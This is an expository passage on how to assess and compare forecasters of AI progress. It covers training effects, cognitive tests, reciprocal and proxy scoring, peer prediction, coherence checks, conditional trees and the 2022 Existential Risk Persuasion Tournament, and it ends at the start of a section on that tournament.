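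Open-mindedness has weaker evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed all four years of the project and found that neither open-mindedness nor grit predicted accuracy, while cognitive ability did in every year. Part of the problem may be the questionnaires, which ask people to describe their own thinking. When Himmelstein and colleagues gave an eight-item version to paid online workers, its reliability was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 means all the items measure the same thing.

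The link between accuracy and frequent revision is firmer, but it doesn't show that revising more often makes anyone more accurate. People who revise often may simply care more or follow the news more closely. An organiser can still pick forecasters by how often they revise.

### An hour of training

Experimental evidence suggests that training affects forecasting accuracy. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to a tutorial of less than an hour or to no tutorial, and Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' accuracy over the following months.

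| Season | People trained | People not trained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

For someone who would otherwise score 0.20, a 10% improvement means 0.18. That is a worthwhile improvement for an hour of training, if the figures are right. The group averages printed for the last season favour the untrained group, apparently because someone swapped the two numbers. The analysis also leaves out everyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, so it applies only to people who kept forecasting.

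The tutorial covered several principles, including how to average independent evidence and when to trust a statistical model. The principle most clearly associated with accuracy was starting with a base rate, the frequency of an event in a class of similar cases. Chang and colleagues give the example of the American intelligence assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, made before the 2003 invasion. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, and 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, compared with 17% (3 of 18) in the Middle East. Chang and colleagues found no record that analysts had considered any of these base rates.

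A base rate is only a starting point. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise it when evidence arrives:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{probability of the evidence if it is false}}$$

Three countries out of 18 is about 17%, or odds of 3 to 15 (0.2). A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. To move from 17% to 95%, analysts would have needed evidence 95 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it didn't. Iraq's own history would have supplied some of that evidence, but an analyst who starts from 17% at least has to ask where the rest comes from.

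Experience alone improved accuracy much less than training. People returning for another year were no more accurate than newcomers in the same group, although those who made more forecasts per question usually did better. It is unclear which parts of the tutorial work, because everyone in the trained group received all of it. Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since begun a study of separate training modules, and in their *Forecasting Training Survey* they asked people to predict how much each would help.

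### Bias, information and noise

Two people can have the same Brier score for different reasons. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää and colleagues proposed the BIN model to separate them. The model assumes that an event happens when a hidden quantity *Z*\* is above zero, and that each forecaster works from an imperfect impression of it, *Z*. Then

$$\text{bias} = E(Z - Z^*), \qquad \text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z) - \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

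Bias is a steady tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in a person's probabilities across questions that follows what happens. Noise is the rest of the variation, as when someone says 30% on Monday and 45% on Tuesday though nothing has changed.

An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 per question to the Brier score, whether it is a consistent bias or random. If an organiser averages the forecasts of ten people who make such errors, the added score stays at 0.01 when they all share the same bias, but falls to about 0.001 when their errors are random and independent. Lack of information leads to poor discrimination, which averaging can't fix if all ten people lack the same information.

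Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project and found that lower noise consistently contributed to the gains from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together. The training result is odd because the tutorial was intended mainly to correct biases. It suggests that a set routine, such as always looking up a base rate first, helps partly by making people more consistent.

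The model needs known outcomes, so it can't yet show whether AI experts and superforecasters disagree about the distant future because of bias or because one group has better information. It could mislead even on resolved AI questions. If progress in one period surprised nearly everyone, their forecasts would look biased, although the same people might err in the other direction in the next period.

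### What the Forecasting Proficiency Test measures

Running a nine-month tournament is an expensive way to find good forecasters. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* as a one-hour substitute. It combines cognitive tasks with a few real forecasting questions.

Some of the tasks measure whether people handle proportions correctly. When people choose between a 1-in-10 and a 9-in-100 chance of winning, many are drawn to the second because nine is more than one. Psychologists call this error denominator neglect.

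Other tasks test Bayesian reasoning. In a classic version, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, another holds the reverse, and the experimenter picks a bag at random. She draws four chips, putting each one back, and three are red. The chance that she has the mostly red bag is 84%, since each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. People commonly revise too little and give a lower figure.

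Pattern tasks ask people to continue a series of numbers, complete a grid of shapes or extend a graph. For example, the series 2, 5, 11, 23 continues with 47, because each number is one more than double the last. Decision-rule tasks test whether people can correctly apply a given rule for choosing among products, such as taking the cheapest one with no rating below three. Base-rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence, so the test measures more than general intelligence.

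*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two samples from the same project. In the first, 170 people recruited through Facebook took a set of tests that produced 20 scores, and answered 15 forecasting questions in a separate session. In the second, about eight months later, 1,194 people took the same tests and answered 36 questions. For each question, people forecast the future value of a published series on economics, politics or entertainment. They gave a range of values with probabilities attached, and the researchers scored the forecasts with a proper scoring rule.

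The correlation between the average test score and forecasting accuracy was about 0.70 in the first sample. In the second sample, which was seven times as large, it was 0.67, even when the researchers scored people using settings estimated from the first. This is fairly convincing evidence, at least for short-run questions of this type.

### What it means to explain 75% of the variance

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that its test explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy. If an organiser uses the test to predict each person's accuracy, her squared errors will add up to a quarter of what they would be if she assumed everyone was average, so her typical error will be half as large.

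Explaining 75% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. The cognitive tests alone take 103 minutes in full and have a correlation of about 0.7, which explains slightly less than half the variance, so much of the test's predictive power must come from its forecasting questions. Applicants need only an hour to answer those, but the organiser has to wait a month or more for them to resolve.

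If test scores and accuracy both follow bell curves, the correlations translate into results that matter more to someone choosing forecasters:

| | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two people | Top-fifth scorers who are also in the top fifth for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected cognitive tests, 17 minutes | 0.61 | 71% | 50% |
| All cognitive tests, 103 minutes | 0.70 | 75% | 56% |
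| Forecasting Proficiency Test, one hour | 0.87 | 83% | 71% |

These rates are far better than chance, which would give 50% and 20% in the last two columns. They get worse for more selective groups. On the same assumptions, only about half of the top 2% on the Forecasting Proficiency Test would be in the top 2% for accuracy.

The real figure is probably lower, because the cognitive tests measure weak forecasters more precisely than strong ones. Merkle and colleagues estimated each test's precision at different levels of ability and found that most tests were more informative below the average than above it. Many good forecasters get nearly everything right on an easy test, so their scores barely differ. The scoring method makes this worse by counting any score above the original sample's best as equal to it.

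Two-thirds of proven superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so an organiser who admitted only the top quarter would turn away a third of them. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters did. Such skill may be much more common than the original 2% suggested, or the questions may have been too easy to reveal any advantage the superforecasters had.

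Any such figure also depends on who takes the test. Suppose it explains a share *R*² of the variance in the general population, and an organiser uses it on a group whose test scores are only *u* times as spread out. The share it explains within that group is

$$R'^2 = \frac{u^2R^2}{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}$$

If the spread is half as wide, the 75% falls to 43%, and the 45% for cognitive tests alone falls to 17%. Most people who forecast AI professionally have already passed through demanding technical courses and competitive jobs, so a numeracy test would reveal much less among them than among people recruited on Facebook.

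### A test that adapts to the person

Easy tests provide little information about a strong forecaster's ability. Merkle and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that chooses each test based on earlier results, using an item response model like the one Setti and colleagues applied to forecasts. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. The computer estimates the forecaster's ability from the result, gives her the remaining test that should provide the most information per minute about someone at that level, and then updates the estimate. If the tests so far supply information *I*, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√*I*, so halving the error takes four times as much information.

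The researchers tried this on the stored answers of 146 people from the first sample. The opening test, on denominator neglect, takes two or three minutes, and its score alone correlated at more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. Under the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to pick the more accurate of two forecasters two times in three. The correlation reached about 0.60 after half an hour of testing and 0.67 after an hour, and the remaining tests added almost nothing.

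Tailoring the tests to each person mattered less than choosing efficient tests. The procedure put the tests in nearly the same order for everyone, so Merkle and colleagues suggest that organisers could use one fixed order. To find excellent forecasters, organisers need harder tests more than better ways of ordering the existing ones.

### Tests compared with past accuracy

Himmelstein and colleagues compared tests with track records, using two seasons of a later US government tournament. In the 2018 season, 326 volunteers spent about 50 minutes on tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, then answered questions from a set of 188 on world politics. Together with age, gender and education, the tests explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between people. In 2019, with 547 paid online workers and a shorter set of tests, the figure was 11%.

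These percentages are much lower than those from the Forecasting Proficiency Test project, probably in large part because the participants and study design were different. In the tournament, people chose their own questions and answered at different times, which makes their accuracy harder to measure. People who volunteer for a forecasting tournament may also be more alike than members of the public are. Chang and colleagues found similar results in the Good Judgment Project, where training, practice, ability and motivation together explained only 10% to 20% of the variance.

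In both seasons, once 20 questions had resolved, a person's forecasting record predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. After 80 questions in the first season, the record, tests and background together explained 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy. In the second season, it took 200 questions for them to explain 53%.

A tournament includes some people who are careless or wildly overconfident, and a record of 20 questions is enough to identify them. Such a record would be nearly useless for ranking the best ten people, since it can take 400 questions to separate two forecasters who differ by ten percentage points.

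Early in the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made was the best indicator of their skill. Their estimated accuracy became a better indicator only after about 40 questions. Returning to a question repeatedly shows effort and willingness to revise, which an organiser can see before any questions resolve. The number of forecasts lost most of its predictive value in the second season, when people had to make at least five per session to be paid.

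Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 20 studies and ranked the signs of forecasting skill roughly by strength. Past accuracy came first, followed by agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as frequent updating, and psychological tests. Expertise, including qualifications and knowledge of the subject, came last. Tests are therefore most useful to an organiser at the start, when there are too many applicants and no records of their accuracy.

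### What written reasons reveal

Forecasters often explain their probabilities in writing, and those explanations are available years before the outcome is known. In the last season of the Good Judgment Project, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick the tutorial principles they had used. The forecasters ticked at least one principle on 69% of their 6,714 explanations. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes were more accurate than those with no principle ticked. Forecasts whose explanations cited lessons from past mistakes were less accurate, probably because people write about their mistakes after making them.

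The text of a forecaster's explanation may be better evidence than a ticked box, because ticking a box is easy. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2021), Karvetski and colleagues used software to analyse explanations from several tournaments. The best forecasters referred to comparison classes more often, and were more likely to weigh conflicting considerations and reach a conclusion that took account of both sides. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, made other people's writing more like theirs.

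An assessor could look for these features in an essay about AI in 2050, but they are easy to imitate. Applicants who know that assessors reward base rates and counterarguments will include them. Software that counts comparison classes also can't judge whether the forecaster chose a sensible one. Earlier office software and the industrial revolution both count as comparison classes for AI, but they lead to very different forecasts.

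### What the tests leave out

Forecasting AI probably takes some technical knowledge. The answer to a question about a benchmark may depend on how its designers score partial answers, or on whether developers can improve results by using more computing power on each attempt. Someone who is excellent at Bayesian reasoning but doesn't know these things will put the wrong probabilities into Bayes' rule.

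Studies of political forecasting don't settle whether subject knowledge helps, partly because the measurements were poor. The political quiz that Himmelstein and colleagues used had a reliability of 0.44 in the first season, and a shorter version had a reliability of zero in the second. The Good Judgment Project added a lesson on political science to its tutorial in 2013, but Chang and colleagues found no link between using the lesson's principles and forecasting better. Neither result is much evidence about deep technical expertise. Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings would hold in fields that forecasters know well.

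Short tests also don't measure how well people reason about trends without precedent. In a number series, the rule that produced the first four numbers also produces the fifth, so people do well by assuming that the pattern will continue. Someone forecasting AI has to judge whether a trend will continue, such as whether companies can keep increasing the computing power they use when each increase costs more than the last. Sensitivity to base rates could even be a handicap if it leads people to dismiss anything that has never happened before.

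Nobody appears to have built a test of either ability and checked it against accuracy on resolved AI questions. About 85 forecasters answering the same questions would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between accuracy and, for example, scores on a machine learning quiz. It would be harder to account for the pace of AI progress, which affects the answers to so many of the questions. If people who know more about machine learning also expect faster progress, the study would have to cover periods when progress was slower than they expected as well as periods when it was rapid.

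## How can forecasters be compared on questions that have no answer yet?

Nobody can compute a Brier score today for a forecast about 2060, so assessors who want to compare forecasters sooner need a substitute for the outcome. Most proposals use other people's forecasts, which makes them intersubjective measures. Others check whether a forecaster's own answers are consistent with each other, or use nearer events that should change her forecast of the distant one.

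### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecast of another skilled group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks both teams the same question. The further a person's forecast is from the other team's median, the smaller her prize. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

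Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who departs from the others loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they must coordinate without talking.

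This argument assumes that everyone who works hard on the question expects others who do so to reach the same answer. That is doubtful for AI, where specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after four months of argument in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A forecaster who expects such a split has to guess which camp the other team's median will fall in.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions in early June 2021 about the end of that month, such as the oil price and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They told one random group that the five best Brier scores would earn $100 each, and another that the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, they chose the winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered separately. The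 errors below are scaled so that the control group's average is 0, and lower is better.

| | People | Median error, best estimate | Median error, whole range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on people's best estimates (p = 0.40 for the difference), but Brier scoring did slightly better when the researchers scored the whole range of values each person gave (p = 0.03). So people try about as hard to match a good panel as to match reality, at least on questions a few weeks ahead. But the experiment compared the accuracy of groups under different incentives and didn't check whether the individuals with the best reciprocal scores were also the most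 accurate, which is what someone comparing forecasters needs to know.

A second study used the method on questions that no outcome could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, first with no new policy and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Later research supported part of the ranking, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The evidence was weaker for a three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

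The forecasters were much too optimistic about the death toll. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had been almost 317,000 by late September. The two teams could agree on the relative merits of policies while making the same error about the pandemic as a whole.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

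Private information is another problem because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team could therefore find an obscure article in a foreign language, but not an AI company's unreleased test results, which outsiders can't find. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the researchers suggest keeping membership anonymous or scoring people against several teams.

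### Reciprocal scores in the tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most prominent use of reciprocal scoring on AI questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guessing what other people would guess, rather than for predicting extinction.

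According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. If skill at predicting others' views is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates.

A less flattering explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose the median participant puts some risk at 1%, and two participants each assume that everyone agrees with them. The one who puts the risk at 1% will get a nearly perfect reciprocal score and the one who puts it at 20% will get a terrible one, although neither has shown any insight into the risk or into other people.

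The tournament's results are consistent with this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. But they favour a less flattering explanation, that forecasters look for evidence confirming their views when they face little risk of being proved wrong. They point out that the same participants' forecasts were particularly extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones.

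Forecasters' accuracy on real events gives no reason yet to prefer high or low estimates of long-run risk. After 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that correlations between short-run accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Forecasters who were good at predicting their peers' forecasts, however, tended to give low estimates.

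A fairer test would score everyone on how well they predict each camp's views separately. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but accurately predicts what worried specialists believe isn't just projecting her own view.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

Other methods look for useful information in the gap between what people think and what they expect others to think. Researchers call this approach peer prediction. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score for choosing answer *k* is

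$$\ln\frac{\text{share who chose } k}{\text{share the group predicted for } k}$$

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards good predictions of the shares.

Suppose an organiser asks AI researchers whether AI will do most office work by 2040. They all predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. Everyone who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and everyone who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

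This encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Suppose everyone knows that the share of researchers who privately think yes is either 60% or 20%, and at first considers the two equally likely. A researcher who thinks yes should raise the chance of the higher share to 75%, so she expects 50% of the group to agree with her. A researcher who thinks no expects only 33% to say yes. The first researcher therefore believes that the rest of the group underestimates how common her view is. If the group is large and everyone else is honest, she expects to score 0.11 by saying yes and −0.19 by saying no. The researcher who thinks no expects to score 0.05 by saying no and −0.28 by saying yes.

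The calculation requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about the possible groups and to differ only in their opinions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues, which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. That is useful when people might hide what they think, as employees of AI companies might, but honest answers aren't necessarily accurate. In the example, everyone who said yes gets 0.41, whether they based their answer on a careful model or on a film.

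Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 as a way to infer the truth from people's opinions. It selects the answer that is more common than the group predicted. For example, when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong. If 65% say yes but the group predicted on average that 75% would, "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct. An assessor could then give credit to the people who chose it.

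In the example about office work, the rule picks "yes", although 70% of the researchers said no. Few other methods of combining opinions can overrule a majority. But the rule depends on a minority knowing something that the majority doesn't, and nobody knows what office work will be like in 2040 in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. An opinion can also become surprisingly popular because it is spreading. If an impressive new model makes many researchers privately more optimistic, and each of them thinks her colleagues haven't changed their minds, the rule will pick the optimistic answer whether or not it is right.

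### Scoring against a stand-in for the outcome

Proxy scoring requires less of the forecasters. They just give their probabilities, and the organiser scores these against an estimate of the true probability. Jens Witkowski, Pavel Atanasov and two co-authors developed the idea in 2017. If *q* is the forecast and *y* is the proxy, for example the average forecast of other skilled people, the score is (*q* − *y*)². When the proxy is right on average, so that its expected value is the true probability *p*, the expected score is

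$$E\left[(q-y)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + \text{Var}(y)$$

The second term is the same for everybody, so the forecaster closest to the truth gets the best expected score, just as under the Brier rule. Proxy-based scores are often less noisy than Brier scores, because a proxy can be 30% or 40%, while an outcome can only be 0 or 1.

If the proxy is wrong by an amount *b*, the first term becomes (*q* − *p* − *b*)², and the forecaster whose own error is closest to *b* gets the best score. Suppose the true probability of an AI milestone is 40% and the panel's average is 15%. A forecaster who says 38% scores 0.053, while one who says 17% gets a better score of 0.0004. The two scores would be reversed if the forecasts were compared with the true probability.

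The tests of WOMAC are good evidence that proxies work on ordinary questions. WOMAC uses the forecasts of accurate peers as its proxy, and it needs some resolved questions to identify those peers. An organiser could identify them by their accuracy on near-term AI questions, then use their forecasts as the proxy on distant ones. This assumes that the people who are best on near-term questions are also best on distant ones.

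An organiser can calculate proxy scores from old forecasts made by people who didn't know they would be scored this way. Forecasters who do know have a reason to guess what the panel will say, as they do under reciprocal scoring.

### When the consensus is wrong

The main objection to all this is that comparing forecasters with one another rewards agreement, even when most of them are mistaken. Write each person's forecast as the truth, plus an error *b* that everyone shares, plus an error *e*ᵢ of her own. The difference between her forecast and the group's average is then

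$$(\theta + b + e_i) - (\theta + b + \bar{e}) = e_i - \bar{e}$$

A reciprocal or proxy score can detect an erratic forecaster but not a mistake that the whole group makes, because a shared error cancels out when forecasters are compared with one another.

Scoring forecasters by their distance from superforecasters can favor the less accurate forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Suppose one participant had said 3% and another 50%. Scored by squared distance from the superforecasters, where lower is better, the first would have received 0.00005 and the second 0.23. Their Brier scores, which measure squared distance from the actual outcome, would have been 0.94 and 0.25.

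Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that the panel should consist of people with excellent records, so that nobody has a reason to expect it to be biased. This is persuasive for geopolitics, where superforecasters earned their records, but less so for AI. On four AI benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while domain experts had given 24.6%.

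A dissenter can also try to change the consensus. If she has a good argument and the teams share their reasoning, others will adopt her view and her score will recover. This works only if people are open to persuasion, and few in the tournament were.

A more promising approach is to divide the panel by school of thought and test how well forecasters predict each group's views. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. An organiser could similarly ask forecasters to predict the answers of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon and of people who don't. This avoids rewarding the larger camp for its size. However, it identifies people who understand the debate, and even someone who understands both sides perfectly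 can still pick the wrong one.

The objection matters less when the scores are used for screening. Many people in a large group are careless or confused about probability, and their forecasts scatter widely, so it is reasonable to look more closely at the work of someone with a poor intersubjective score. But a poor score doesn't justify dismissing the one participant who expects fast progress and has explained why in detail.

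### Probabilities that contradict each other

Checking for coherence avoids the crowd altogether. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, and an assessor can test this without knowing anything about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives these answers in one sitting:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will AGI exist by the end of 2040? | 40% |
| Will the world reach the end of 2050 without AGI ever having existed? | 65% |
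| Will transformative AI arrive by the end of 2050? | 10% |
| If AGI exists by the end of 2040, will transformative AI arrive by the end of 2050? | 50% |

Each answer could be reasonable on its own, but they can't all be right. Her second answer implies a 35% chance of AGI by 2050, which is less than the 40% she gave for 2040. Her first and last answers imply that the chance of transformative AI by 2050 is at least 40% × 50% = 20%, twice the figure she gave.

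Even strong forecasters make the second kind of mistake. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked superforecasters and AI experts for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and for the same probability if some earlier event happened. Their survey software checked that

$$P(\text{extinction}) > P(\text{extinction if the event happens}) \times P(\text{event})$$

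and asked people to revise answers that failed. The forecasters often failed at first. Small probabilities make this easy to do. For someone who puts extinction at 0.25% and the event at 20%, the conditional probability can't exceed 1.25%, although 5% might feel like a natural reaction to alarming news.

An incoherent forecaster can improve her Brier score before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the forecaster in the table replaces her 40% for 2040 and her implied 35% for 2050 with 37.5% for both. Adding the Brier scores on the two questions gives:

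| | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2040 | 0.7825 | 0.7813 |
| AGI arrives between 2041 and 2050 | 0.5825 | 0.5313 |
| AGI doesn't arrive by 2050 | 0.2825 | 0.2813 |

She does better in every case, but in two of them the gain is about 0.001. It matters far more whether 37.5% is close to right, and we can't tell that from coherence, because someone who answers 0% to every question about AGI is also perfectly coherent.

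Coherent people seem to be somewhat more accurate on questions with known answers. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, improved on a simple average of people's probabilities by correcting contradictions within each person's answers and giving more weight to people who had made fewer of them. This may be partly because people who take care over one answer take care over the others. Coherence is weaker evidence of accuracy about AI timelines, where two careful people can disagree by decades without either contradicting herself.

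Coherence checks also lose their value for comparing forecasters once they become routine. If software prompts everyone to fix contradictions, as McCaslin and colleagues' survey did, an assessor can't tell from the final answers who initially contradicted themselves. To use coherence, the assessor has to keep the forecasters' first answers or ask related questions weeks apart.

### Finding events that should change people's minds

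McCaslin and colleagues mainly aimed to find early indicators, which are near-term events that should shift someone's belief about the distant future. They used conditional trees, diagrams that start with a forecaster's current probability of the distant outcome and branch on whether each earlier event happens.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each interviewee to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then to name events that were at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best event, gave a new probability of extinction supposing it had happened, and repeated this for later dates. Question writers turned the results into 75 forecasting questions with detailed resolution criteria.

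To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her belief. Let *U* be extinction and *c* the earlier event. Then

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c),P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U|\text{not } c),P(U)\big)$$

where *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1−*a*) ln((1−*a*)/(1−*b*)) is the expected gain in logarithmic score from moving from *b* to *a*, if *a* is right. They divide this by the most that anyone starting from *P*(*U*) could learn, which gives the share of her uncertainty that the question should remove.

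A forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 3%. If an event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 9%, learning whether it happens would remove about 9% of her uncertainty on average. For a more dramatic event that would raise her estimate to 30% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the average reduction is 3.5%. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and the question writers sometimes changed the details to make them more probable.

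Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the questions, and seven of them later rated popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

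The comparison favoured the interviews. The same superforecasters had already given one-minute judgments on all 75 questions, which helped decide which ones went forward, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Platform users have no particular reason to favour questions that bear on extinction. A single enthusiastic rater could also raise a question's average, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it. The result shows that people can find more informative questions by looking for them, though the factor of nine is very uncertain.

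Even the better questions were not very informative. The seven interview questions for 2030 would remove about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. Eleven experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six answering each, and their views were often quite different:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or other basic services | 3.55% | 1.26% |
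| By 2030, specialists agree that a pathogen able to threaten extinction is feasible and could be cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AGI has passed a set of tests for whether it is aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The experts expected the questions resolving in 2030 to remove 0.63% of their uncertainty on average, and the later questions to remove 5.9%. This makes the argument hard to settle early, because the people most worried about AI, who put the probability of extinction at 17% on average, don't expect events before 2030 to change their minds much.

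An informative question may also do nothing to bring two forecasters together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is the amount by which a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. They measure disagreement by how much each would gain, in expected logarithmic score, from adopting the other's probability if the other were right. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction at 1% and a worried forecaster puts it at 20%, and consider two possible events:

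| | Both think the event 20% likely | Sceptic thinks it 5% likely, worried forecaster 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's estimate if it happens, and if it doesn't | 4%, 0.25% | 15%, 0.26% |
| Worried forecaster's estimate if it happens, and if it doesn't | 40%, 15% | 26%, 6% |
| Disagreement now | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Expected disagreement afterwards | 0.70 | 0.16 |

The first event would lead both forecasters to change their forecasts in the same direction, leaving them slightly further apart on average. The second event would remove about three-quarters of their disagreement, because they expect different outcomes and one of them will be surprised. (The calculation gives the event a 26% chance, a compromise between their two views.) To compare these two forecasters, an organiser should therefore look for events that they disagree about and that both consider important.

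Such a question still tests only part of what forecasters believe. If the event happens, the worried forecaster was right to think it likely, but we still won't know whether 26% is a sensible estimate of the probability of extinction given that event. McCaslin and colleagues warn that there is little evidence that conditional forecasts are reliable. The method is also laborious, since producing the 75 questions took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers.

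McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for their probability of extinction again once the 2030 questions resolve, and comparing it with what they had said they would believe. Suppose the sceptic said she would move from 1% to 15% if the event happened, but it happens and she still says 1%. She may have learned other things since then that lowered her estimate, and an assessor should ask her what they were. If she can't name any, her earlier conditional forecast probably didn't reflect what she believed.

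## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately so far?

Enough AI forecasts have now resolved to compare several groups' predictions with what happened. AI specialists have been more accurate than superforecasters, and nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. It is less clear whether the more accurate forecasters understood AI better or just tended to expect fast change, in years when change happened to be fast.

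### The tournament of 2022

The most careful comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the institute's full report, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of posts about the findings, reverses these numbers. The experts typically worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear war or climate change at universities, research labs or think tanks.

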